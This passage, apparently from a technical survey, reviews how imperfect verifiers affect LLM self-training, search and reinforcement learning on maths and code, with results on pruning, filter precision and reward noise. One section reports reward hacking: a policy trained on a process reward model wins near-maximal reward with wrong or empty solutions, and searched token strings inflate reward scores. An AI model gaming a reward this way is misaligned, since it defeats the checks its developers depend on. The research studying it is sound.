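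Branching would distort training if every ending counted in full, so when three endings share one beginning, the pipeline gives each a third of the weight. In a test with 15 extra endings per tree, training updates deviated from the correct average direction by a relative error of 0.49 without the weights and about 0.13 with them. Some bias remains when the evaluator chooses the branching points after seeing how the earlier attempts turned out.

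On four Qwen3 models, the method improved average accuracy over PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. It also raised coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts is correct, by 0.4 to 2.3 points. An evaluator's blind spot could still misdirect the extra attempts, but it could no longer remove a promising start to a solution from the data.

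*SteadyThought* (2026) deals with a policy that abandons good ideas by itself. Its pipeline looks for a promising thought in an answer and builds a preference pair starting there. The preferred continuation pursues the thought, and the rejected one is the original text, in which the model abandoned it. The method depends heavily on identifying promising thoughts correctly, because a mistake would train the policy to persist with a bad one.

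### How often a search drops a valid path

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of wrongful pruning. It studies step-level beam search, which is simpler and harsher than Monte Carlo tree search. The policy writes a batch of first steps, a verifier ranks them, and the search keeps only the best few. The policy then extends each of these in eight ways, the verifier ranks the results, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. The search never returns to a path it has dropped.

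The experiments used two kinds of verifier. An outcome-supervised value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. It was trained on complete solutions (100 per problem for MATH), each labelled by whether its final answer was correct. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, and it was trained on a public dataset with step-level labels. All the policies and verifiers were built on Mistral 7B or DeepSeekMath 7B.

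The baseline was plain sampling, in which the policy writes complete solutions without a verifier. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions and were measured on coverage. Matching the number of finished solutions favored the search, which wrote about eight candidate steps for every one it kept. The table shows how many points of coverage the search gained or lost relative to plain sampling with DeepSeekMath 7B. MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, the hardest.

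| MATH level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

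A verifier helps at every level when a single solution is generated, but hurts at every level when 32 are. Plain sampling keeps finding solutions to new problems as the number of attempts grows, while the search keeps applying the same ranking. On level 5, the process reward model's advantage of 2.5 points with one solution became a deficit of 37.8 points with 32. Its training data was noisy and some steps had no labels, which may have worsened its results.

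Yu and colleagues then looked for where failed searches went wrong. They examined searches in which the value model chose 8 of 64 candidates to keep at each step. They counted a partial solution as valid if the policy reached the right answer from it at least once in 4 attempts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or in 16 attempts on MATH. Depending on the model and dataset, between 77% and 89% of the failed searches had produced a valid path at some step but discarded every valid one. In the remaining failures, the policy had produced no valid candidate at some step.

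These percentages depend on the definition of a valid path. A lucky guess can make a flawed beginning look valid, as happened with the accepted answers that Rao and colleagues re-examined. Some of the kept paths may also have been valid even though none of their test completions succeeded. If each completion from the eight paths had a 1% chance of success, all 128 would fail about 28% of the time. The percentages also apply only to the value model, since the researchers did not run the same analysis for the process reward model.

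As the policy generated more candidate first steps, up to 256, valid ones appeared for more problems, but the verifiers' success at keeping at least one of them barely improved, levelled off or even declined. Most failures occurred where valid candidates were rare. A stronger verifier might do much better, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger models or more training data would help.

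### From a failed search to a trained policy

Yu and colleagues measured search but did not retrain a policy on the surviving solutions, so the effect of this pruning on a trained policy is an inference. A pipeline that gathered its data through such a search would have solutions to far fewer of the hard problems than one that sampled freely, and the next policy would have less to learn from on those problems. It is unclear how far this applies to ReST-MCTS, because its search can return to a neglected branch.

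A direct test would train two policies from the same set of search trees. The first would learn only from the solutions that survived pruning, and the second would also learn from correct solutions completed from the pruned branches. The closest experiments test parts of this comparison.

Random rejections seem to do little damage. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning experiment in which the verifier was set to reject 10% of correct answers at random. Coverage at 32 attempts fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Wrongful pruning, however, falls more heavily on hard problems, so it is not random.

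Egashira and colleagues discuss two cases that suggest when such an error becomes serious. When their checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and, after a delay, went on improving. But if a verifier rejects everything from a domain, the policy gets no useful signal there and cannot improve by training on it. By analogy, a policy could adapt to a search that prunes one style of solution by using another, but it could not improve on problems where the search prunes every valid path.

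The clearest evidence that search can spoil training comes from simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual animal run. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) took a program that learned well without search and let search choose its actions. Its performance consistently fell, even though it predicted what would happen next about as accurately as a similar program that benefited from search.

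They traced the decline to the value function, the evaluator in these programs. Search collected the data, but the value function's training targets were based on the actions the ordinary policy would take. The value function therefore had to score actions for which it had little suitable data, and it scored them too high. Overrating actions is the opposite error from pruning valid solutions, and none of the tasks involved mathematics, but the result shows that data collected through search can make the evaluator itself worse.

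### High rewards for wrong solutions

A process reward model can also err by accepting too much. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, with no answer key. The paper summarizes the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, and the two reward models it tested failed in different ways.

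With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy's output for every problem was only the same sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step.

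The scoring rules help explain the difference. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success at each step, and the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. The Qwen model checks for errors, and they used its lowest score for any step. Under this rule, a solution that makes a promise but contains no mathematics can get the maximum score because it has no mathematical errors.

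To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the researchers had another language model reword the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new AIME problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain from training. The other 57% remained, but this does not show that the reasoning improved, since the policy still got almost every problem wrong.

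A test of the reward model before training could easily have missed this bias. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, a larger Skywork model's scores changed by only 0.02 on average. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered that model's scores by only 0.15, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen model. The researchers also searched for strings of up to 100 tokens, the units of text that a model reads, that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Such a string raised the small Skywork model's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The Qwen model withstood this attack but then failed completely as a training reward.

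These experiments are a severe case because AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy, which left little correct work for any reward to reinforce. ReST-MCTS would have rejected most of these outputs, since it checks final answers against an answer key. A pipeline without a key, such as Chain of Preference Optimization, lacks this protection.

Evaluators can also catch a smaller share of errors as the generator improves, even when no one uses them as a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A verifier that works in the first round of self-training may therefore let through many more errors a few rounds later.

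### Verifiers trained on deception, and searches that trust them less

One response is to train the verifier against an opponent. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) set up a game between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a generator and a process reward model that acts as the verifier. The generator rewrites a correct solution step. It earns a point if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The verifier gains a point for each right verdict and loses one for each wrong verdict. As the verifier improves, the generator has to find subtler errors. Half of the verifier's training examples are correct steps from reference solutions, and the rest come from current and earlier generators. The earlier generators are included so that the verifier doesn't forget how to catch their errors.

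Other models scored 3.4 points higher on average on mathematics problems when guided by the resulting verifier than by the strongest competing process reward model, and 5.3 points higher on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Most of the benefit was on problems unlike the training data. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, the verifier beat one trained by the ReST-MCTS method by 3.7 to 6.4 points across four solvers. On MATH-500, which resembles the training data, it was level with that verifier or slightly behind. Juneja and colleagues measured how much the verifier helped during search, but did not use it as a training reward or test whether a policy could learn to fool it.

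The method may also create its own blind spot. A program checks whether the generator's step is really wrong by comparing it with the reference solution, including the numbers and the order of operations. If a correct step differs from the reference, the program could mark it as an error, and the process reward model would learn to reject a valid alternative.

Chang and colleagues scored each action by the lowest estimate from several value functions, so an action had to score well with all of them. This corrected the overrating, and the new program outperformed earlier methods, both with and without search, on more than 50 control tasks. In mathematics, the same protection against false positives could increase wrongful pruning, because a single low score would be enough to eliminate a sound but unusual step.

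Search can also rely less on the verifier. Yu and colleagues drew the surviving candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the highest-ranked ones. A setting called the temperature controls how much the scores matter. At a temperature of 10, the draw is nearly uniform, since a candidate rated certain to succeed is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one rated hopeless. The search still kept a valid path more often at this setting than when it followed the ranking, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on level 5 problems when the training data had no problems at that level.

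A verifier with completely random scores would have done about as well as random selection. This one did worse, which suggests that it misjudged similar candidates in the same way and often filled the top eight places with variations on one mistake. A blind spot would have this effect, but Yu and colleagues did not sort the lost paths by method or style to see what they had in common.

The other remedy was to finish each partial solution once and score the result with the same value model before deciding whether to keep the partial solution. Relying entirely on this second score improved selection by 1.7 points on MATH and 2.5 on the unfamiliar level 5 problems, much less than nearly random selection did. A complete solution gives the value model more information, but any errors in how the model scores complete solutions remain.

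## Rejection sampling of code and the cost of each kind of error

Pipelines for code can run a finished program, so they don't need a learned model to predict whether a half-written solution will succeed. They therefore tend to use rejection sampling, with an evaluator that executes whole candidates. This evaluator still detects only the faults its developer made it check for, and it can be too lenient or too strict. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each kind of error harms the next policy, first with their video games and then with programming problems.

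### Three rounds with a strict launch check

The games come from a benchmark of 140 design briefs in 15 families, including platformers and strategy games. Zhou and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen3-14B, on ten families and tested it on 25 briefs from four others: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games. Each game is a project for the free game engine Godot, with a configuration file, scenes and scripts. One bad reference between these files can stop the game from running.

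The strict check starts the project without a display and stops it almost immediately. A project passes if Godot exits normally and its error log shows no failure to read a script or load a file. The pipeline keeps at most two passing projects per brief and trains each new policy from the original Qwen3 weights.

| Policy | Candidates that launch cleanly | Briefs with a clean launch in 32 attempts | Candidates that launch and follow the brief |
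|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 8.8% | 84% | 5.0% |
| Round 1 | 13.6% | 88% | 7.4% |
| Round 2 | 30.9% | 100% | 12.4% |
| Round 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 14.4% |

The launch rate improved on all 25 briefs, and three repetitions with different random seeds reached an average final rate of 43.7%. Much of the improvement came from rare successes becoming common. On four briefs, the starting policy had produced no clean launches in 32 attempts, but when the researchers drew 512 more attempts for each brief, it produced between 3 and 23.

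The two launch columns use the same check that selected the training data, but the last column uses a judge that was not used in training and compared each game's scripts with its brief. The last column shows real progress, since games that launch and follow their brief became almost three times as common. But clean launches became almost five times as common, so the share of launching games that follow their brief fell from about 57% to 34%. A launch check cannot detect that a game ignores its brief, and this blind spot may explain some of the fall. The later policies also launched games for briefs on which the earlier ones had failed, and those briefs may be harder to follow.

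### Why the lenient check passed 887 of 888 candidates

Zhou and colleagues then repeated the first round with a lenient check, which opens the project in the same engine and tests only whether the engine exits normally. The lenient check accepted 887 of the 888 candidates, of which only 73 passed the strict check.

When Godot cannot parse a script as valid code, it logs the error, does not load the script, and can still exit with the code for success. If it cannot parse the configuration file, it may open its project manager instead of the game, and that can also end normally. All 815 candidates that failed the strict check contained at least one of these parse errors. The errors were in the log, which the lenient check ignored.

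To keep the datasets equal in size, the researchers trained on 67 projects from each filter. In the lenient set, 54 did not launch cleanly. When the policy was trained on that set, 8.6% of its games on the unseen families launched, compared with 8.8% before training and 13.6% with the strict set, so the whole first-round gain was lost.

The 54 broken projects in the lenient set seem to have done active harm. Training on that set produced no gain, even though it also held 13 clean projects. A policy trained on the strict set still reached 11.3% after the set was cut from 67 projects to 8, so a shortage of good projects does not explain the lenient set's result. The evidence is thin, because a test with 25 briefs can barely detect differences of two or three points.

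Two further comparisons kept the number of added projects at 67. Adding exact copies of human reference projects lowered the launch rate to 5.6%, so the gain did not come from extra training on known good work. Adding projects written by a later policy, all of which passed the strict check, raised the launch rate to 22.4%. Sets of projects that pass the same check can therefore differ greatly in what a policy learns from them.

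### Half-clean data and half the gain

A launch check gives only a yes or no, so Zhou and colleagues sought a finer measurement using the introductory problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises with hidden tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares its output with the expected one. After light training on 300 solutions, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first attempt. It then wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems.

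The researchers built three training sets of 1,300 programs. Training on programs that passed every test raised first-attempt accuracy to 25.5%. Training on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it to 22.5%. Training on valid programs that failed at least one test left it at 20.3% and lowered the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 41.5% to 38.3%.

These sets differ in more than precision, since each filter also favours certain problems. The next experiment removed that difference. It started from a set of 1,300 correct programs and replaced some of them with wrong programs for the same problems. Zhou and colleagues trained 23 policies at each level of precision:

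| Share of programs that are correct | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain if strictly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is closely proportional to precision. The earlier set of programs that all failed some test fits this rule, since both precision and gain were zero. By the same rule, a developer whose surviving answers are 55% wrong, as in the worked example of the survivor formula, would get a little less than half the gain that clean data offers. The rule comes from a single round of training a small model on easy problems, and nobody has shown that it holds for large models or over many rounds.

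### Wrong programs admitted and correct programs hidden

A set that is half wrong also has half as many correct programs, so the table does not show which change lowers the gain. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects using a set of 944 correct programs. Removing a quarter of them lowered the gain by 0.91 points, which is within the margin of error. Replacing that quarter with copies of the remaining programs had no measurable effect. Replacing it with wrong programs lowered the gain by 2.17 points, so the wrong programs themselves caused most of the loss.

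Another experiment compared the two errors directly. The policy wrote 48 programs per problem, which gave the researchers a large stock to draw on. They then simulated filters with different faults, and again trained on 944 programs each time:

| Simulated filter | Change in accuracy compared with a perfect filter (points) |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the admitted programs are wrong | −1.58 |
| Three quarters of the correct programs are hidden | −0.03 |
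| A 25% error budget, split evenly between the two errors | −0.87 |

The middle result has a margin of roughly 0.7 points either way, so a small loss is possible. Still, discarding three out of four correct programs had remarkably little effect, whereas admitting one wrong program in four did clear harm.

The result depends on every problem keeping the same number of training examples, a condition the researchers imposed. If a problem has 20 correct programs and the training set needs two, hiding 15 leaves five to choose from. The policy loses some duplicates and near-duplicates, but it still trains on a correct solution to that problem.

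An ordinary pipeline gives no such guarantee. Suppose a filter rejects each correct program with a probability of 75%, independently of the others. If a problem has 20 correct programs, the filter rejects all of them only 0.3% of the time. If it has two, the filter rejects both 56% of the time, and if it has one, 75% of the time. Even random rejections therefore remove mainly the hard problems, which tend to have fewer correct programs, unless the developer draws more attempts to compensate.

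The result is also limited to filtering. When the same study used the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, false negatives disrupted training more than false positives did.

### Verifiers that reject every solution to a task

A filter that wrongly rejects the same share of correct programs on every problem does less harm than one that rejects every solution of one kind. If a filter rejects all recursive programs, for example, other solutions can keep each problem in the training set, but the next policy gets no recursive examples to train on. If the current policy can solve a problem only with recursion, that problem drops out of the training set too.

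Current models often make this error when they write the filters. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked them to write a verifier for each task, a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The tasks included calling software tools, changing records in simulated businesses and repairing code. The study then ran each verifier on hidden solutions, including several valid alternatives per task. The best model, GPT-6-astra, wrote verifiers that rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. The other 18 models' verifiers were also better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

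In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analyzed, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. In a separate batch from GPT-6-astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected every solution, depending on the settings. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that the same number of false rejections would hardly have affected a training pipeline if they had been spread evenly across tasks. Because they were concentrated in these verifiers, they would instead remove about a third of the tasks.

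In one of these tasks, a bank customer wanted to close a credit card. GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier whose list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, which the task allows. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions in the hidden set. In another case, a list of keywords for office items omitted headphones, so the verifier counted two items instead of three and again rejected all nine valid solutions.

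The models tested their verifiers before submitting them, but in the cases that Yin and colleagues examined by hand, the tests could not reveal the fault. Some models tried only solutions that already fitted the mistaken rule. Others never got a correct solution to pass and submitted the verifier anyway. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases do not show how common each mistake is. They also did not train policies on the surviving solutions.

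### Four times as many attempts

Developers can also use more computing power to generate more candidates, in the hope of finding better ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this on APPS by sampling either 8 or 32 programs per problem from the policy and applying each of two filters to both sample sizes. One filter kept only programs that passed every test, and the other kept only those that passed at least half but not all. Every training set contained 900 programs.

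Quadrupling the number of attempts raised accuracy by 1.62 points with the strict filter but by only 0.31 points with the lenient filter, a gain indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy was 1.78 points higher with the strict filter and 8 attempts than with the lenient filter and 32.

All the sets were the same size, so the benefit could not come from more data. Extra attempts can produce the first correct program for a problem that the policy failed eight times, and the strict filter then adds that problem to the training set. The lenient filter adds another faulty program instead. Yu and colleagues found a similar limit in mathematics, where generating more candidate steps produced more valid ones but the verifiers did not get better at keeping them.

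Both filters run the same tests, so the strict one takes no more computation per program. But it accepts fewer programs, so filling a training set of a given size takes more attempts. In the game experiment, a developer would have needed about twelve times as many candidates with the strict filter as with the lenient one. The number of extra attempts falls as the policy improves.

### Strict tests that thin out the hard problems

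In contrast to the results above, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) found in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* that strict filtering did more harm than good. In their pipeline, a language model wrote the problems, the solutions and the tests. They trained Cohere's Command 7B model on 70,000 of the resulting programs, 70,000 public examples and a small amount of other text.

Requiring a program to pass two generated tests instead of one improved accuracy by 3 points, but requiring three or four made it worse. The share of surviving problems that a model rated as hard shrank with each added test. Training data was generally better when programs had to pass 60% or 80% of the tests rather than all of them.

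The benefit of relaxing the pass threshold depended on the tests. Gureja and colleagues compared thresholds of 70% and 100% on a difficult benchmark. With simple tests, the lower threshold reduced the score by half a point because it let in more bad programs. It raised the score by a point when the tests targeted neglected parts of the code and edge cases.

Human programmers also reviewed the simple tests for 300 Python programs. They rated only 21% of the test suites as both correct and complete, and another 53.6% as correct but incomplete. Of the programs that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed new tests that junior experts wrote. Some of those programs may still have been wrong, since the experts' tests could also have gaps, but the filter had evidently discarded many usable programs.

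### How both results can hold

Strict filters fail in this way when the tests contain errors. Suppose a model writes eight tests for a problem, and each has a 10% chance of expecting the wrong output. The chance that all eight are right is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. On the other 57% of problems, a filter that requires a perfect score rejects every correct program, however many the policy writes. A filter that requires only six passes keeps correct programs on 96% of problems, but it also keeps faulty programs that fail no more than two tests.

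Zhou and colleagues used the tests that came with APPS. These tests rarely reject enough correct programs to empty the training set, and in the first round the policy found passing programs for 527 of the 1,500 problems. Relaxing a filter recovers correct programs only if the tests were rejecting them, and when Zhou and colleagues admitted any program that passed at least half the tests, accuracy fell by about a point.

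The two studies also treated the mix of problems differently. Zhou and colleagues held it fixed in their main comparisons, whereas Gureja and colleagues filled their 70,000 places from whatever had passed, so a stricter filter made the training set easier. Gureja and colleagues showed the effect of the mix in a separate experiment with loosely checked programs, where training on a set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than training on one with those proportions reversed.

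When they kept the problems the same, their result agreed with that of Zhou and colleagues. For each of about 41,000 problems, they took one program that passed the tests and one that failed. The policy trained on the passing programs scored 3 points higher than the one trained on the failing programs. So correct programs are better training data than wrong ones for the same problem, but a filter can lose that advantage by removing the problems that are most useful for training.

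This effect can be strong enough to make wrong programs look like better training data. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) trained 14-billion-parameter models on solutions, with reasoning, from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. One training set had 151,251 solutions that passed their tests, and the other had an equal number that failed. The model trained on failed solutions scored 52.3% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, while the one trained on passing solutions scored 47.0%. Their scores on a second benchmark were almost level. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions belonged to harder problems, and they decided to prioritize variety of problems over correctness in their dataset.

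Their comparison does not show that errors are good for training, because the two sets covered different problems. The source of the solutions may also matter. A failed attempt by a far stronger model can contain pages of reasoning that the student could not have produced, while a policy's own failures mostly contain mistakes it already makes.

### Test suites that miss slow programs

The word "clean" in these experiments means that a program passed the available tests, and tests can miss errors. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, checked programs against the official tests or the online judging systems of programming contests. They then measured the precision of the synthetic tests in TACO, a widely used collection, and of their own improved tests:

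| Difficulty | TACO tests, programs by a 7B model | Improved tests, same programs | TACO tests, programs by GPT-4o | Improved tests, same programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 76% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| 4 and above | 18% | 56% | 63% | 82% |

On the hardest problems, more than four out of five of the small model's programs that passed the TACO tests were wrong. The share was much lower for GPT-4o's programs, as one would expect if fewer of them were wrong to begin with.

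Many of the missed programs gave the right answers but were too slow for the contest's time limit, a fault that accounted for 30% of the language models' wrong programs. Small or random test inputs seldom reveal it. For instance, a program that adds up distances in a tree may run quickly on random trees but be too slow on a tree that forms one long chain. A filter without such an input has a blind spot for a whole class of slow algorithms, and training a policy on the programs that pass doesn't favor fast algorithms over slow ones. To build stronger tests, He and colleagues had a language model describe plausible flawed solutions and write programs that generate inputs to defeat them.

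They also state that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. That figure covers the whole collection, while Zhou and colleagues used only its introductory problems, where the tests are probably more reliable. Still, some of the "correct" programs in their training sets must have been wrong. If the held-out tests miss the same errors, part of the measured gain could come from wrong programs that pass those tests.

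A policy can get worse even when a better filter selects its training data. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 of its own programs, one per problem, and tested it on 105 problems. First-attempt accuracy fell from 38.5% to 36.0% after training on programs that passed the improved tests, to 34.0% on programs that failed them, and to 32.8% on randomly chosen programs. The test set is too small for the difference between the last two results to mean much. The filter still helped, since training on the passing programs raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 56.2% to 60.0%.

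### Gains from unfiltered programs

Some of the benefit of self-training does not depend on whether the training programs are correct. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple had Qwen3-30B write one program for each of about 10,000 problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, ran no tests, and trained the model on the rest. Its first-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On hard problems, the share solved within five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

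Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a model picks each next word or symbol. At some points in a program, only one continuation is right, but the model gives a little probability to many wrong ones. At other points, several continuations would work, such as a loop or a recursive call. The researchers sampled with a setting that evens out the odds among likely continuations and cuts off the unlikely ones. They argue that training on those samples makes the cut-off permanent, so the model makes fewer mistakes where only one continuation is right and can still vary its approach where several would work. Adjusting the sampling settings without training raised accuracy to 43.5% at most.

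A stress test used such high sampling randomness, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, that about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code and many drifted into gibberish. Training on these outputs still raised accuracy to 48.1%, so correct programs can hardly have been the main cause of the improvement.

This limits what Zhou and colleagues' proportional rule can explain, but it does not contradict their comparison of filters. Their own set of failing programs produced no gain, so unfiltered training evidently works only with the right model or sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues did not train on a filtered version of the same samples, so their results do not show how much a correctness check would have added.

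## Random and systematic errors when the verifier is the reward

In the code pipelines, the verifier's verdict determined whether a finished program entered a training set. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a problem, the verifier scores the attempt, and training makes similar attempts more or less likely depending on the score. A false negative therefore trains the policy to avoid a good answer, instead of only removing that answer from the data. The policy also changes after every batch, so within a few hundred training steps it can shift towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

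### From verdict to training signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm. The policy generates a group of attempts, often eight, at one problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

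Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. With an accurate verifier, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier rejects one of the correct attempts, that attempt has the same advantage as the wrong ones, −0.38. If the verifier accepts one wrong attempt along with the two correct ones, all three have an advantage of 1.29. When all eight attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

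### Youden's index and the direction of learning

Youden's index sums up a verifier's accuracy in one number:

*J* = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that decides by coin toss has a *J* of 0. *J* is negative if the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong attempts than of correct ones. The MATH-500 error rates that Gupta and Joshi cite give a *J* of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

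Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the sign of *J* determines whether training helps. Correct attempts earn an average reward equal to the true-positive rate, and wrong attempts earn the false-positive rate, so the difference is *J*. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, turns this into a difference in advantage of *J*/σ. If *p* is the probability that an attempt is wrong, a simplified model of GRPO gives

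rate of change of *p* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*² · (1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except *J* is positive. If *J* is above zero, wrong attempts die out. If *J* is zero, the policy only drifts at random, and if *J* is negative, wrong attempts take over. Rad and colleagues call the change at zero a phase transition. As long as *J* is positive, noisy training should end at the same accuracy as clean training and only take longer. They estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

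The theory has exceptions. If the policy never produces a correct attempt, training has none to reinforce. Many developers also penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point, so it settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower *J* then worsens the final result as well as slowing learning.

### Two passes over 10,000 programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

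| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The reversal at zero is clear, since a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The results do not show that noise only slows learning, because training stopped after two passes over the problems, with the noisier runs still behind. Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up. Over those two passes, the gain was roughly proportional to *J*.

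The two runs with a *J* of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, so the kind of error matters too. The factor σ in the equation can explain the difference. When a policy is right 13% of the time, a verifier that rejects most correct attempts gives very few rewards. This makes σ small, so each reward has a large effect. A verifier that accepts most wrong attempts rewards nearly everything, and the resulting difference in advantage is less than half as large. The two kinds of error slow learning equally when the policy is right half the time. Above that, the equation predicts that false negatives slow it more.

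### The same *J* with two kinds of error

Zhou and colleagues compared the two errors on programming problems that the policy already solved 25% to 75% of the time. They trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps using GRPO with a group size of eight. One verifier accepted a quarter of the wrong programs and another rejected a quarter of the correct ones, so both had a *J* of 0.75. They ran each setting with eight random seeds.

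| | Accurate verifier | Accepts 25% of wrong programs | Rejects 25% of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no learning signal | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Size of the training updates (gradient norm) | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
| True success rate of the policy's attempts | 69.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

False negatives produced the largest updates, but many of these moved the policy in the wrong direction. If all eight programs in a group are correct, an accurate verifier gives them equal rewards, and the policy does not change. A verifier that rejects each correct program with a probability of 25% has a 90% chance of rejecting at least one of the eight, and training then moves the policy away from a correct program. False positives cannot occur in such a group because it contains no wrong programs.

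In the same researchers' filtering experiments, hiding three quarters of the correct programs did no measurable harm, so the harm from a false negative depends heavily on how training uses the verdict. On new problems, the policy trained with false negatives scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained with false positives. The uncertainty range for that difference runs from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 point higher, so it is unclear which error does more lasting damage.

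### Tolerance for random noise

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue that a verifier can make some errors and still be useful for training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts at a problem, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. With clean rewards, programs passed an average of 89.0% of the tests on 90 validation problems late in training. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. At 40%, the best score fell by more than 8 points. The uncertainty is larger than the smaller losses, and at 20% noise the true loss could be almost 3 points.

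Reversing a whole group turns every advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability *q*, the average signal is 1 − 2*q* times the clean one. At 20% noise, the average signal has the same direction as the clean one and 60% of its strength. *J* is also 0.6 at this noise level.

Errors that affect individual attempts scramble the ranking within a group and seem to do more harm than errors that affect whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of groups. They ran the experiment with individual attempts only twice.

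Other random-noise experiments had broadly similar results, with some exceptions. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered it by 0.6. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though *J* was still 0.4.

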